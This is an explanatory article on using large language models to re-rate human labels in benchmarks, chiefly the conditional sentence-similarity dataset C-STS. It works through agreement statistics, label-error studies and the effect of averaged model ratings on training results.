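# Language models as re-annotators of benchmark ratings: agreement with people, use of the rubric, and the value of written justifications

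## What does it mean for a language model to re-rate a benchmark, and how is agreement measured?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, and researchers use it to compare computer systems on the same task. The answers in an arithmetic benchmark are facts, but in much of language research they are people's judgements, such as a score of 3 out of 5 for the quality of a summary or a number for how alike two sentences are. A *rating* is any number that a person or a model gives an item on a fixed scale. An item's *label* is the rating that the dataset stores as the answer.

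Human labels in benchmarks contain mistakes, because an annotator misreads a sentence or because the instructions leave a case open and two annotators settle it differently. A wrong label penalizes every system that gets the item right, and a system trained on wrong labels learns the errors. *Re-rating* (also called relabelling or re-annotation) means giving a new rating to an item that already has a human label, in order to check, replace or adjust that label.

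Re-rating a benchmark by hand is slow. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, found problems in a dataset of 18,908 sentence-similarity items, and their four annotators re-rated 2,834 of them. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to re-rate 14,176 items from the same dataset. Both are large language models, programs trained on a great deal of text that write replies to the text they receive.

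### One pair of sentences, two ratings

That dataset grew out of a task called semantic textual similarity, or STS, in which a rater says how alike two sentences are in meaning. The trouble is that "alike" depends on what the rater looks at. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, put the problem as a sum. Suppose a pair of sentences has several separate aspects, and write sim₁, sim₂ and so on for the similarity on each. The overall rating is then

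similarity = w₁ × sim₁ + w₂ × sim₂ + …, with the weights w adding up to 1.

Raters aren't told how much weight to give each aspect when judging similarity, so two careful people can weight the aspects differently and give different ratings without either having misread anything. Conditional STS (C-STS) removes this choice by having raters judge similarity on only one named aspect, the *condition*.

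One of their sentence pairs is about tennis. In the first sentence, a female player leaps and swings her racket in front of an audience. In the second, a young lady in white plays while a ball girl fetches a ball behind her. The label is 5, the top of the scale, under the condition "the sport being played" and 1, the bottom, under "the number of people". A plain STS rater who gave the two aspects equal weight would have rated the pair 3, which fits neither aspect.

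### What the model receives

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a prompt that asks a model to rate something: an instruction, a criterion and perhaps its definition, sometimes a role for the model, worked examples, a reference answer if one exists, and the output format. The definition matters most for re-rating. A *rubric* is the written account of what each point on the scale means, and any special rules.

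The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used opens with a five-point rubric from the original dataset. A 1 means that the sentences are completely dissimilar with respect to the condition, a 2 that they are dissimilar but on a similar topic, a 3 that they are roughly equivalent but something important differs or is missing, a 4 that only unimportant details differ, and a 5 that they are completely equivalent. For conditions that begin "number of", the model should instead count explicitly, so that "a man and a woman" makes two people, and give a 5 if the numbers match and a 1 if they differ. If a sentence gives only an approximate quantity, such as "many" or "a few", the model should apply the general rubric.

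Further down, the prompt gives five items with their ratings filled in, one for each point on the scale. A prompt that includes a few such examples is called a *few-shot prompt*. In one example, a giraffe lies on the ground in the first sentence and stretches its head up to a ledge in the second. The condition is "animal's posture", the rating is 1, and one sentence explains the rating.

The prompt specifies the output format between the rules and these examples. The output is a small structured record containing the rating and a one-sentence *justification*. The justification is the reason a model writes for its rating, which is separate from the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer. In this prompt the rating field comes first, and a language model writes its output in order, so it has already written the rating when it begins the justification.

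### Three ways to differ from the label

Suppose the model returns a 1 and the dataset has a 4. That gap can mean quite different things.

A disagreement over a rating may be defensible. One C-STS item compares a man and woman in a booth with three people at a restaurant table, under the condition "the number of people". The human label is 4. Someone who thinks two is close to three will give a 4, while someone who thinks only that the numbers differ will give a 1, and the five-point rubric alone does not specify which is right. Researchers call this human label variation, which *EVADE* (2025) defines as annotators giving different but plausible labels to the same item. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate such variation from error in a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label they gave, and the explanations were then judged in a second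 round on whether they supported the labels.

If the rubric includes the special rule that different numbers get a 1, a model that correctly counts two people and three people but still answers 4 has *misapplied the rubric*. Without that rule, the same answer would be defensible, so nobody can tell the two cases apart unless they know which rubric the rater had.

A *hallucinated label* depends on a detail that the text omits or contradicts. Tu and colleagues give an example from a related use of a model, in which GPT-3.5 answered a question about "the amount of plates" in each of two sentences. For a sentence about a couple of small pieces of cake on a white plate, it answered two small pieces of cake. For a sentence about a paper plate with a sandwich and a slice of pizza, it answered one plate. Both sentences have one plate, so the counting rule calls for a 5, but a rating based on those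 answers would compare two with one and give a 1.

A check for hallucination should catch hallucinated labels and nothing else. If it also flagged every defensible 1 where the dataset has a 4, it would only be measuring agreement. The check must also cover items where the model and the dataset agree, because a hallucinated label can match the human one by chance. For example, a model that misreads two sentences as each mentioning three people, when each mentions two, will still give a 5.

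Agreement statistics measure how much two raters differ, and they can contradict one another about the size of that difference. They also do not distinguish between these cases. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared three common agreement statistics across a range of models and found that they showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into where the disagreement came from.

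### Measuring agreement on five items

Suppose people rate five items 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and a model rates the same items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The model ranks the items in the same order as people do but rates each one a point lower. Whether it agrees with people depends on whether agreement means giving the same order or the same ratings.

*Exact agreement* is the share of items on which both give the same number. Here it is 0. It treats a small difference between ratings the same as a large one. It also doesn't correct for agreement by chance, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that it therefore overstates agreement.

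*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap, here 1 point. It doesn't show the direction of the gap or whether the rater can tell items apart. A model that rated all five items 4 would also have a mean absolute error of 1.

*Spearman correlation* replaces each rating with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, though papers on C-STS multiply it by 100. The five items have a correlation of 1 because shifting every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranks. A model can therefore correlate perfectly with people and still be consistently harsher or more lenient than they are, a weakness that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out.

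*Cohen's kappa* corrects exact agreement for luck. With pₒ for the observed share of matches and pₑ for the share expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The chance term comes from how often each rater uses each number. People and the model each use 2 on one item in five, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the same is true of 3. People use 4 once and the model uses it twice, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Neither 1 nor 5 is used by both, so those ratings add nothing. The total, pₑ, is 0.16, and kappa is (0 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about −0.19, which is worse than chance even though the model's ordering is flawless.

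Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as much a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, and weighting by squared distance gives 0.73 for the same ratings. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when one answer dominates. If two raters each call 95 of 100 replies safe and 5 unsafe, but never pick the same unsafe ones, they match on 90 replies. The expected number of matches by chance is 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa.

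*Krippendorff's alpha* is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled across items. It can be computed with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The user has to choose a distance rule, which sets how much each difference between ratings counts. For the five items, alpha is −0.15 if all differences count equally and 0.72 if they are penalized by squared distance. An alpha reported without its distance rule is therefore close to uninterpretable. Geijer and colleagues add that alpha does not separate a systematic shift from random scatter.

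The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, asks what share of all the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement form for a single rater:

ICC(A,1) = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (k − 1)MSₑ + (k/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ)).

The MS terms are mean squares, a standard measure of variation, for items (i), raters (r) and the residual (e); n is the number of items and k the number of raters. In the example they are 3.4, 2.5 and 0, so the ICC is 3.4 / (3.4 + 0.4 × 2.5), or 0.77. The one-point shift adds the last term in the denominator, which lowers the ICC. A second form, the consistency ICC, drops that term and gives 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both when they differ, because a consistency ICC higher than the absolute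 one is a sign of systematic bias.

ICC has a weakness too, because it depends on how varied the items are. If people had rated the five items 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the model had again rated each one point lower, the absolute ICC would drop from 0.77 to 0.38 even though the model's error would be the same.

### Why one figure does not settle it

The conflict is clearer with a second model, which rates the five items 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. It matches people on the first four but gets the last one badly wrong, as a model might after misreading a sentence.

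| Measure | Model one point low throughout | Model with one bad miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.19 | 0.75 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (any difference counts in full) | −0.15 | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.77 | 0.24 |

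The second model agrees better with people in four rows, and the first does in three. Five items are far too few for a real study, but a thousand items with the same two patterns would show the same conflict. Which model is better depends on how the ratings will be used. Someone who only wants to rank items can use the first model's ratings as they are, and someone who wants new labels on the old scale can add a point to each. The second model's ratings can't be corrected so simply, because somebody has to find the bad item first.

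For this reason *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures together. Correlations show whether a model puts answers in the right order, mean error shows how far its scores are from the human scores, and kappa measures agreement on pass/fail decisions, which a high correlation does not guarantee. It separately uses ICC to measure the reliability of the human graders.

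The *human baseline* is how well people agree with one another on the same items. Without it, even a well-chosen statistic is hard to interpret. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that human judges gave the same verdict 82.7% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.478. The model Qwen 3 reached an alpha of 0.426 against people, which is far below the customary threshold of 0.8 but only slightly below the human baseline.

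### The same answer again, and the right answer

Ratings are *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives the same answer, and *valid* if they reflect what they are supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to unreliability and systematic error to invalidity. If the first model returned 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on every run, its ratings would be perfectly reliable, but we still wouldn't know whether they should be a point higher.

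Some reliability figures reflect the answers being rated more than the rater's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, with the correct verdicts known in advance. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the model and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a marker that made no errors would have received almost the same mediocre score. In simulation, Zhu then held the error rate at the model's 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones revealed a leniency that the coefficient could not show. The model accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

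Re-rating rarely allows a comparison with correct ratings, because the dataset lacks them. Researchers usually measure agreement with human labels instead, which Chehbouni and colleagues class as convergent validity, one of seven kinds of validity. This agreement is only as informative as the labels are accurate, and in re-rating their accuracy is in doubt. A model that matched every label would also reproduce the mistakes, and some of a model's disagreements with the labels may be corrections. To find out which ones are, someone has to go back to the items and look at what the human raters did.

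## What was wrong with the human ratings?

Before anyone rated the sentence pairs in C-STS, Deshpande and colleagues built them from the captions in two photograph collections, MS COCO (about 83,000 images) and Flickr30K (about 31,000). They used an image-recognition model to find photographs that looked alike, then paired their captions. A filter removed pairs that shared too many words and pairs that an existing similarity model rated as too dissimilar. This left pairs whose overall similarity was open to argument, as the task required.

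The researchers gave crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace a qualifying test in writing conditions and rating similarity, and kept the 271 who did well at both. A worker wrote two conditions for each sentence pair, one under which the sentences were similar and one under which they weren't. Other workers then rated the pair's similarity under each condition from 1 to 5, or ticked a box if the condition didn't apply to both sentences. The team collected 20,000 items and kept 18,908 after quality checks: 11,342 for training models, 2,834 for validation and 4,732 for testing.

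The team had three workers independently rate a random sample of 100 items to check how consistent the ratings were. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.61. If the workers used the five numbers about equally often, a pair of them gave the same number on roughly 69% of items on average. That agreement is respectable, but the workers had all passed the same test, and any odd habit they shared would raise kappa.

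A warning sign also appeared in the original paper, where a model could partly predict the labels from the condition alone. Deshpande and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the labels. When it saw both sentences and the condition, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 40.1 with the labels. When it saw only the condition, the correlation was still 28.2, so a fair part of what it learned was which conditions tend to go with high or low labels. Some conditions are also very common. Zhang and colleagues count 16.7% of the dataset as having conditions about the "number of" something, even though the instructions asked workers to prefer more abstract conditions to "the number of people".

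### The re-rating by hand

Tu and colleagues began with a pilot of 150 training items, sampled according to how often each kind of condition occurs. Their annotators followed the original public instructions but matched the stored label exactly on only 40% of items, with a Spearman correlation of 50.4.

When the team went through the disagreements, four problems kept coming up, and they wrote a rule for each.

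| Problem | Example | Old label | New label | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points for a yes-or-no comparison | "Number of people", with one tennis player in each sentence | 3 | 5 | Use only 5 (equal), 3 (possibly equal) or 1 (unequal) |
| Vague condition | "The table", with a dining table and a coffee table | 1 | 3 | Read it as "the type of table" |
| No limit on inference | "Room type", with a toilet and sink in one sentence and a bathroom in the other | 2 | 4 | Infer only what follows directly and with high confidence |
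| Missing information | "Color of animal", with a cat of unstated color and a black cat | 2 | None | Mark the item invalid and remove it |

(The paper prints "equal" and "unequal" the wrong way round in the first rule, but its example makes the intention clear.)

Four researchers and graduate students in linguistics and computer science then applied these rules to the whole validation set. They removed 214 items as invalid and kept 2,620. Their ratings differed from the old labels on 55% of items. The new set has more 1s and 5s and fewer ratings in between, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the many yes-or-no conditions.

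### How much of the 55% is error?

Tu and colleagues call the 55% an "apparent annotation error rate" in one place and, in another, a discrepancy that comes from mistakes, ill-defined conditions and an unclear task. The second description is better, because the figure counts all items on which the two numbers differ, without separating them by cause.

The new rules can't explain all of the disagreement, because the mismatch was already 60% in the pilot, which used the old rules. The rank correlation was also similar, at 50.4 in the pilot and 49.2 between the old and new labels of the validation set. This comparison is rough because the two samples come from different parts of the dataset.

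The original instructions also covered some of the new rules, at least in part. They already included a box for raters to tick when a condition didn't apply, and a warning to the people writing conditions not to ask for the color of an animal when one sentence leaves it unclear, which is the fault in the cat item. So it seems fair to count most of the 214 removed items as failures of the original process. The original instructions also covered part of the new counting rule. Their examples gave "three" and "3" people a 5, two crowds of unknown size a 3, and a man and a woman a 1 under the condition of gender. But they didn't cover close but unequal numbers, as in the item with two diners and three, so that part of the rule was new. Reading "the table" as "the type of table" was also Tu and colleagues' own decision, and another team could reasonably have removed the item as too vague.

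*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gives some idea of how much instructions alone can change people's answers, though on a different task. People labelled the same tweets for offensive language and hate speech under five versions of the task. Across versions, the share of tweets they called offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share they called hateful had one of 2.7. These shifts are modest, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in an overall share, so the proportion of individual labels that changed may be much larger.

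A bigger problem is that a 4 that became a 5 counts as a full disagreement in the 55%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Three experts rated every summary, and any two of them gave the same rating only 60.4% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.584. Disagreement of this kind is weak evidence that 40% of the expert ratings are wrong. When Nahum and colleagues compared model ratings with the crowd workers' labels on SummEval, they ignored one-point gaps, because counting them would have flagged more than half the dataset. They also didn't claim any label errors in SummEval, because its ratings are opinions and no single rating is correct. Tu and colleagues do not report how large their gaps were.

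Zhang and colleagues checked 300 items by hand and judged 69 of the original ratings (23%) to be inaccurate. About a third of those, or roughly 8% of all the items checked, were serious errors, such as a high rating for clearly dissimilar sentences. The 23% figure is also uncertain, because the check came after GPT-4o had reworded the conditions, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention hiding the old and new ratings from whoever did the checking. But it is less than half of 55%, and closer to what most people mean by an error rate. In some items, no rating could be right because the condition itself is faulty. For example, one pair of sentences about hot dogs has the condition "The number of dogs".

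The new labels also have an unknown amount of noise. Tu and colleagues report no agreement figure for their four annotators and don't say whether more than one person rated each item. All four trained on the pilot items, which should have helped, but readers can't tell how often two of them would have differed under the new rules. They acknowledge that some mistakes and subjective judgments may remain.

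Some indirect evidence suggests that the new labels are cleaner. Every model that Tu and colleagues compared, except GPT-3.5, scored at least 40% higher against the new labels than against the old ones. This includes GPT-4, which wasn't trained on either set and so can't have learned the annotators' habits from that training. But the new labels may also be easier to predict because so many of them are at the two ends of the scale.

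### An automatic error finder

Tu and colleagues didn't have the resources to re-rate the full dataset by hand, so they built a tool to point out the labels most likely to be wrong. It works like this:

1. The tool turns each condition into a question, such as "What is the color of the animal?", and GPT-3.5 answers it separately for each sentence in a word or short phrase.
2. A second model converts each pair of answers into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm uses these to group the pairs by topic, such as food, color or number.
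3. Within each group, the tool measures how close the two answers in each pair are and ranks the pairs from least to most similar. It then converts the ranks into ratings from 1 to 5, following a distribution fixed in advance.
4. If this new rating differs from the old label, the tool flags the item.

Suppose a group contains 100 pairs of answers about color, split evenly among the five ratings. The 20 least similar pairs get a 1, the next 20 get a 2, and so on. The pair ranked 90th from the least similar gets a 5, and the tool flags it unless its old label was also 5.

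The team used half of the re-rated validation set to build the groups and distributions and the other half for testing. An "error" here means any item whose old and new human ratings differ. They scored the tool by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are errors) with recall R (the share of errors that the tool flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best F1 was 82.4 out of 100. That sounds high, but errors are very common in this test. Someone who flagged every single item would catch all the errors, for a recall of 1, and would be right 55% of the time. The F1 would be 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or about 71, without reading a sentence. Tu and colleagues compare their weakest result, 74.3, with the 55% error rate and call it significantly higher. The comparison should be with 71. (If the 55% includes the 214 invalid items, the mismatch among the rest is about 51%, and flagging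 everything scores about 68.)

| Distribution of ratings the tool follows | F1 without groups | F1 with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Same as the old labels | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Same as the new labels | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| *Flag every item* | *about 71* | *about 71* |

The 82.4 also depends on information that a user with a fresh dataset wouldn't have. The tool needs the distribution of the new labels, so people must already have re-rated a good sample. The number of groups is whichever number from 1 to 20 gave the highest F1. With only the old labels, the best result is 76.6, about six points better than flagging everything.

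The choice of distribution probably matters for another reason. The new labels contain fewer 2s, 3s and 4s, so a tool that follows their distribution gives those ratings less often. It therefore flags more of the items whose old label was in the middle of the scale, regardless of what the sentences are about. The counting rule presumably changed the labels of many of these items, so some of the tool's success may come from reproducing the new rule rather than from finding sentences that people misread.

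The tool's misses are easier to understand. For one pair under the condition "presence of meat", GPT-3.5 correctly answered "No meat" and "Meat included". These answers are opposites, but their embeddings are close because both contain the word "meat", so the tool treated the sentences as similar. For another pair, the condition was "the kite", and GPT-3.5 answered "Recreational activity" and "High-flying entertainment". This miss is hard to count against the tool, because the annotators couldn't tell what the condition meant either.

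### Wrong labels in other benchmarks

A wrong label is easier to establish when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a benchmark that asks whether a text is factually consistent with a source. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 labelled the items using four different prompts. Where their combined answer differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.486 before the discussion to 0.851 after it, which shows that even experts who know the task well miss things on hard items.

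They found wrong labels on 6.2% of the items from PAWS, 8.1% from VitaminC, 16.9% from MNBM and 21.2% from BEGIN. In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with it.

Averaged over the four datasets, the models disagreed with the label on about 28% of items, but the label was wrong on only about 13%. So when a model and a label differed, the label was wrong a little less than half the time. This share rose with the models' confidence, to over two-thirds when they put more than 95% probability on their own answer.

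The experts didn't review items on which the models and the label agreed, so errors common to both remain. This selection also biases Nahum and colleagues' comparison of nine models, which they scored against the old labels and then against the corrected ones. They used ROC AUC, which measures how well a model separates the two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from second to eighth. Some of this change must be real, since the old labels did contain mistakes. But part of GPT-4's gain comes from the method, because its answers helped determine which labels the experts reviewed, and a review could only confirm a label or change it to the answer that GPT-4 and PaLM2 had given.

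### When the label is only one opinion

Emotions and moral judgments often have no correct label, so *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard. A label is *reasonable* if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it.

The method for finding unreasonable labels puts an item and its label among the worked examples in a prompt, then asks the model to label that same item. The model only has to copy the answer. If it gives a different label anyway, the stored one must be very different from what the model would otherwise predict, so the method flags it and offers the model's answer as a replacement. A label that is merely not the model's first choice should not be flagged.

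Six student researchers, all men in their twenties, judged a sample of the results for emotions in tweets. They rated as reasonable 42 of the 60 labels that GPT-4o had copied, but only 12 of the 39 that it had failed to copy. They preferred its replacement in 31 of those 39 cases. So the method does pick out bad labels, but its results differed from the students' judgments for nearly a third of the labels in each group. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, the difference between copied and uncopied labels was not statistically significant.

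Correcting the labels did little to improve models trained on them. When Chochlakis and colleagues replaced flagged labels throughout two emotion datasets, the F1 of a small classifier rose from 0.652 to 0.653 on one and from 0.689 to 0.692 on the other. When they replaced only the training labels, F1 fell slightly on both.

The models rejected labels that combined several annotators' answers more often than they rejected individual annotators' answers. This finding matters for how benchmarks store human ratings, because a combined label can apparently be harder to defend than the answers that went into it.

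A similar problem occurs in sentence similarity, where the stored label is usually an average. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 PhD-level researchers to re-rate examples from STS-B, a standard similarity benchmark with a scale from 0 to 5. One pair describes someone grating a carrot and a woman grating an orange food. The new average of 2.4 was close to the old label of 2.5, so comparing the two would reveal no problem, but the 15 ratings ranged from 0.5 to 4.5. Presumably some people took the orange food to be the carrot and others didn't, and 2.5 fits neither reading.

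To study such cases on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 14,951 Chinese sentence pairs with about 150,000 ratings. Four trained professionals rated every pair. The team classed 6,051 pairs (40.5%) as contentious because the standard deviation of their ratings was above 0.5. This share doesn't generalize to ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers deliberately looked for pairs that people would disagree about. But training the raters and screening out careless ones didn't eliminate the disagreement, and that finding does apply to ordinary benchmarks.

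The contentious pairs rarely split people into two groups. In a test sample of 2,000, only 11.3% had a substantial second peak in their ratings, and most of the others had ratings spread around one value. An average summarizes such ratings tolerably well if there are enough of them. Four raters were enough for uncontroversial pairs, but the average for contentious pairs kept shifting until about 15 people had rated them, so Wang and colleagues hired 15 more annotators for all 6,051 contentious pairs. For C-STS, Deshpande and colleagues describe repeat ratings only for their sample of 100 items, with three ratings per item.

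## How did GPT-4o and Claude re-rate the C-STS dataset, and what did that show?

Outside that sample of 100, each C-STS label appears to be a single worker's rating, so any mistake that worker makes ends up in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues got two more ratings for each training item, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the label with the average of all three. They chose these models because they ranked well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and didn't use more because of the cost. Their procedure starts with the conditions, though, because one like "The thing that fly" is hard for any rater to use.

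### Rewriting the conditions

The conditions had other faults besides bad grammar. Some were full sentences and others were fragments, and "the climber" doesn't specify which fact about the climber to compare. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them. The prompt included the five-point rubric and required each new condition to be clear, specific and short, to leave out words such as "the", and to be no narrower than the original. The new condition also had to "accurately match human-annotated labels", a requirement that causes problems later. GPT-4o had to justify each change in one sentence, unless it had only removed "the".

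Most of the published rewrites look harmless. For example, "What the person is holding" became "object being held", and "If a tv is present" became "presence of television". But "The setting" became "urban environment", which changes what is being compared. A beach and a forest are different settings, but they are alike in that neither is urban. This rewrite also breaks the rule against narrowing a condition.

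It's hard to tell how often this happened. When Zhang and colleagues checked 300 items by hand, they found that most conditions had lost only their stopwords (words like "the") and that none had changed much in meaning. Elsewhere they write that they "deliberately shifted the semantic focus" of some items in this step. Both can be true if the shifts are rare. Where a shift did occur, the final label averages a human rating of the original condition with model ratings of the revised one.

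### Rating each item again

GPT-4o and Claude then rated every item separately with the few-shot prompt. The prompt included a counting rule because some ratings contradicted one another. On the number of people, the pair of sentences about the couple in a booth and the three people at a restaurant table was rated 4, but a pair about one diver and two divers was rated 1. A pair about a girl on a swing and a child pulling a face was rated 4, although each sentence has one child.

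Conditions about gender have the same problem, but the rule doesn't cover them. For example, a sentence pair about a smiling woman and a happy man was originally labeled 4 for gender. Tu and colleagues had restricted all such yes-or-no comparisons to 1, 3 and 5, while Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary five-point scale for those about gender and age.

None of the five worked examples involves counting, so the models had to apply the special counting rule from its wording alone. Two of the examples use the same pair of sentences about public toilets, rated 2 under "location of trash" and 5 under "room function", which shows that the rating depends on the condition.

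People wrote the justifications in the examples, and the models had to write one for each new rating. Zhang and colleagues say this design "helps the LLM to understand the scoring rubric" and that the model's own justification works as a "self-check mechanism to reduce hallucinations". They don't test either claim by running the prompt without justifications, and the prompt has the model give its rating before it writes the justification.

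### What averaging does to the counting rule

The last step combines the two new ratings with the old one:

new label = (human + GPT-4o + Claude) / 3, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The example with the couple and the three diners has a human rating of 4. If both models count correctly and apply the rule, each gives a 1, and the new label is the average, (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. But the rubric allows only 1 or 5 for explicit counts, so the procedure can produce an invalid label even when neither model makes a mistake.

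The same thing happens for most combinations in which the models are right and the worker was badly wrong.

| Old human rating | New label if both models give 1 | New label if both models give 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

The average reaches the correct end of the scale only if the old rating is within one point of it. Otherwise the new label is one point short, which is still a big improvement on a 4 or a 5 that should have been a 1. The new label is always on the correct side of the middle.

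The leftover error affects the order of the items, and so the Spearman correlation. Two items that each compare two people with three should be tied, but after averaging, one may have a 1 and the other a 2 because two workers originally rated them differently. Taking the median of the three ratings would have given both items a 1. Still, averaging protects a correct human rating against one model's mistake, and when Zhang and colleagues compared several combinations, the average of all three ratings gave the best training results.

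The new label in one of the seven published before-and-after examples can't have come from this formula. The first sentence describes a man on a couch with a laptop, and the second describes a computer desk with nobody at it. The condition is "number of people", and the label goes from 4 to 1. With a human rating of 4, the formula can't give a label below 2. Perhaps the table shows a model's rating in that row by mistake, or some items were handled differently. A reader with the released data could count the "number of" items labeled 2, 3 or 4, though some of these labels would be legitimate because the sentences give only rough quantities.

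### How far the new ratings moved

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models' ratings resembled careful human ones by comparing them with Tu and colleagues' re-rated labels on the 30% of validation items set aside for testing. The Spearman correlation was 62 for GPT-4o and 66 for Claude.

The original workers' labels have a correlation of 49.2 with the same re-ratings across the whole validation set, so both models ordered the items more like Tu and colleagues' annotators than the workers did. The comparison favors the models, because their prompt included a version of the annotators' counting rule, which the workers never saw. It is also unclear how far a model could improve on 66, since there is no figure for agreement among the annotators themselves.

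In the training set, the kappa between the old labels and the new averaged ones was 0.247. If the five ratings are about equally common, that corresponds to an exact match on roughly 40% of items. This is low given that the old labels make up a third of the new average, and the models' own ratings must have differed from the old labels even more.

Zhang and colleagues read the low kappa as evidence of significant revisions. It is, but kappa can't distinguish corrections from other changes, and the formula itself causes some changes. An original rating of 5 stays a 5 only if the two model ratings add up to at least 9. If both models rate the same item 4, its new label is 4, which unweighted kappa counts as a full disagreement.

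### The check of 300 items

The manual check is the only direct evidence on whether the changes were right. Zhang and colleagues judged 69 of the 300 old ratings inaccurate. They found the new ratings accurate "in most cases", with 28 (9%) one point away from "the human ratings". They don't specify which human ratings they mean. The old labels seem unlikely, because if only about 40% of them match the new labels, about 180 of the 300 should differ, not 28. Presumably the checkers would have rated those 28 items one point higher or lower.

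By the same estimate, about 180 labels changed but only 69 of the old ones were inaccurate. The re-rating therefore corrected many errors, but more than 100 of its changes replaced ratings that the checkers had accepted. Most of these were probably one-point changes, where either rating is defensible.

Zhang and colleagues give few details about the checking. They write that "we" did it, which suggests the three authors. They don't report the number of checkers, whether two people judged the same item, how often checkers agreed, or whether they were blind to which rating was old. Blinding matters here because people who designed a procedure may be quicker to accept its output. Showing the two ratings in random order without labels would have dealt with the problem with little extra work.

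Gaps like these are common in language research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers described how the annotators were recruited, but they mentioned training for only 18.7%. They also gave less information when people evaluated a model's output than when people built a dataset.

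### How large is the training gain?

Zhang and colleagues' main argument for the new labels is that a model trained on them makes better predictions. The model comes from Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, and it works in four steps:

1. A large embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, encodes the condition twice, once in the context of each sentence. For "color of dress", one embedding should lean toward orange and the other toward grey.
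2. The method subtracts the embedding of the condition on its own, which removes whatever the two have in common just because both are about the color of a dress.
3. A small trained network compresses each result from 4,096 numbers to 512.
4. The cosine similarity of the two compressed embeddings, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, is the predicted similarity.

Only the small network learns from the C-STS labels, so if everything else stays fixed, a change in its score should reflect a change in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report four combinations, all scored against human re-ratings.

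| Conditions in training | Ratings in training | Conditions in the test | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 68.54 |
| Original | Original | Rewritten | 69.68 |
| Rewritten | Original | Rewritten | 69.39 |
| Rewritten | Averaged with the models' | Rewritten | 73.93 |

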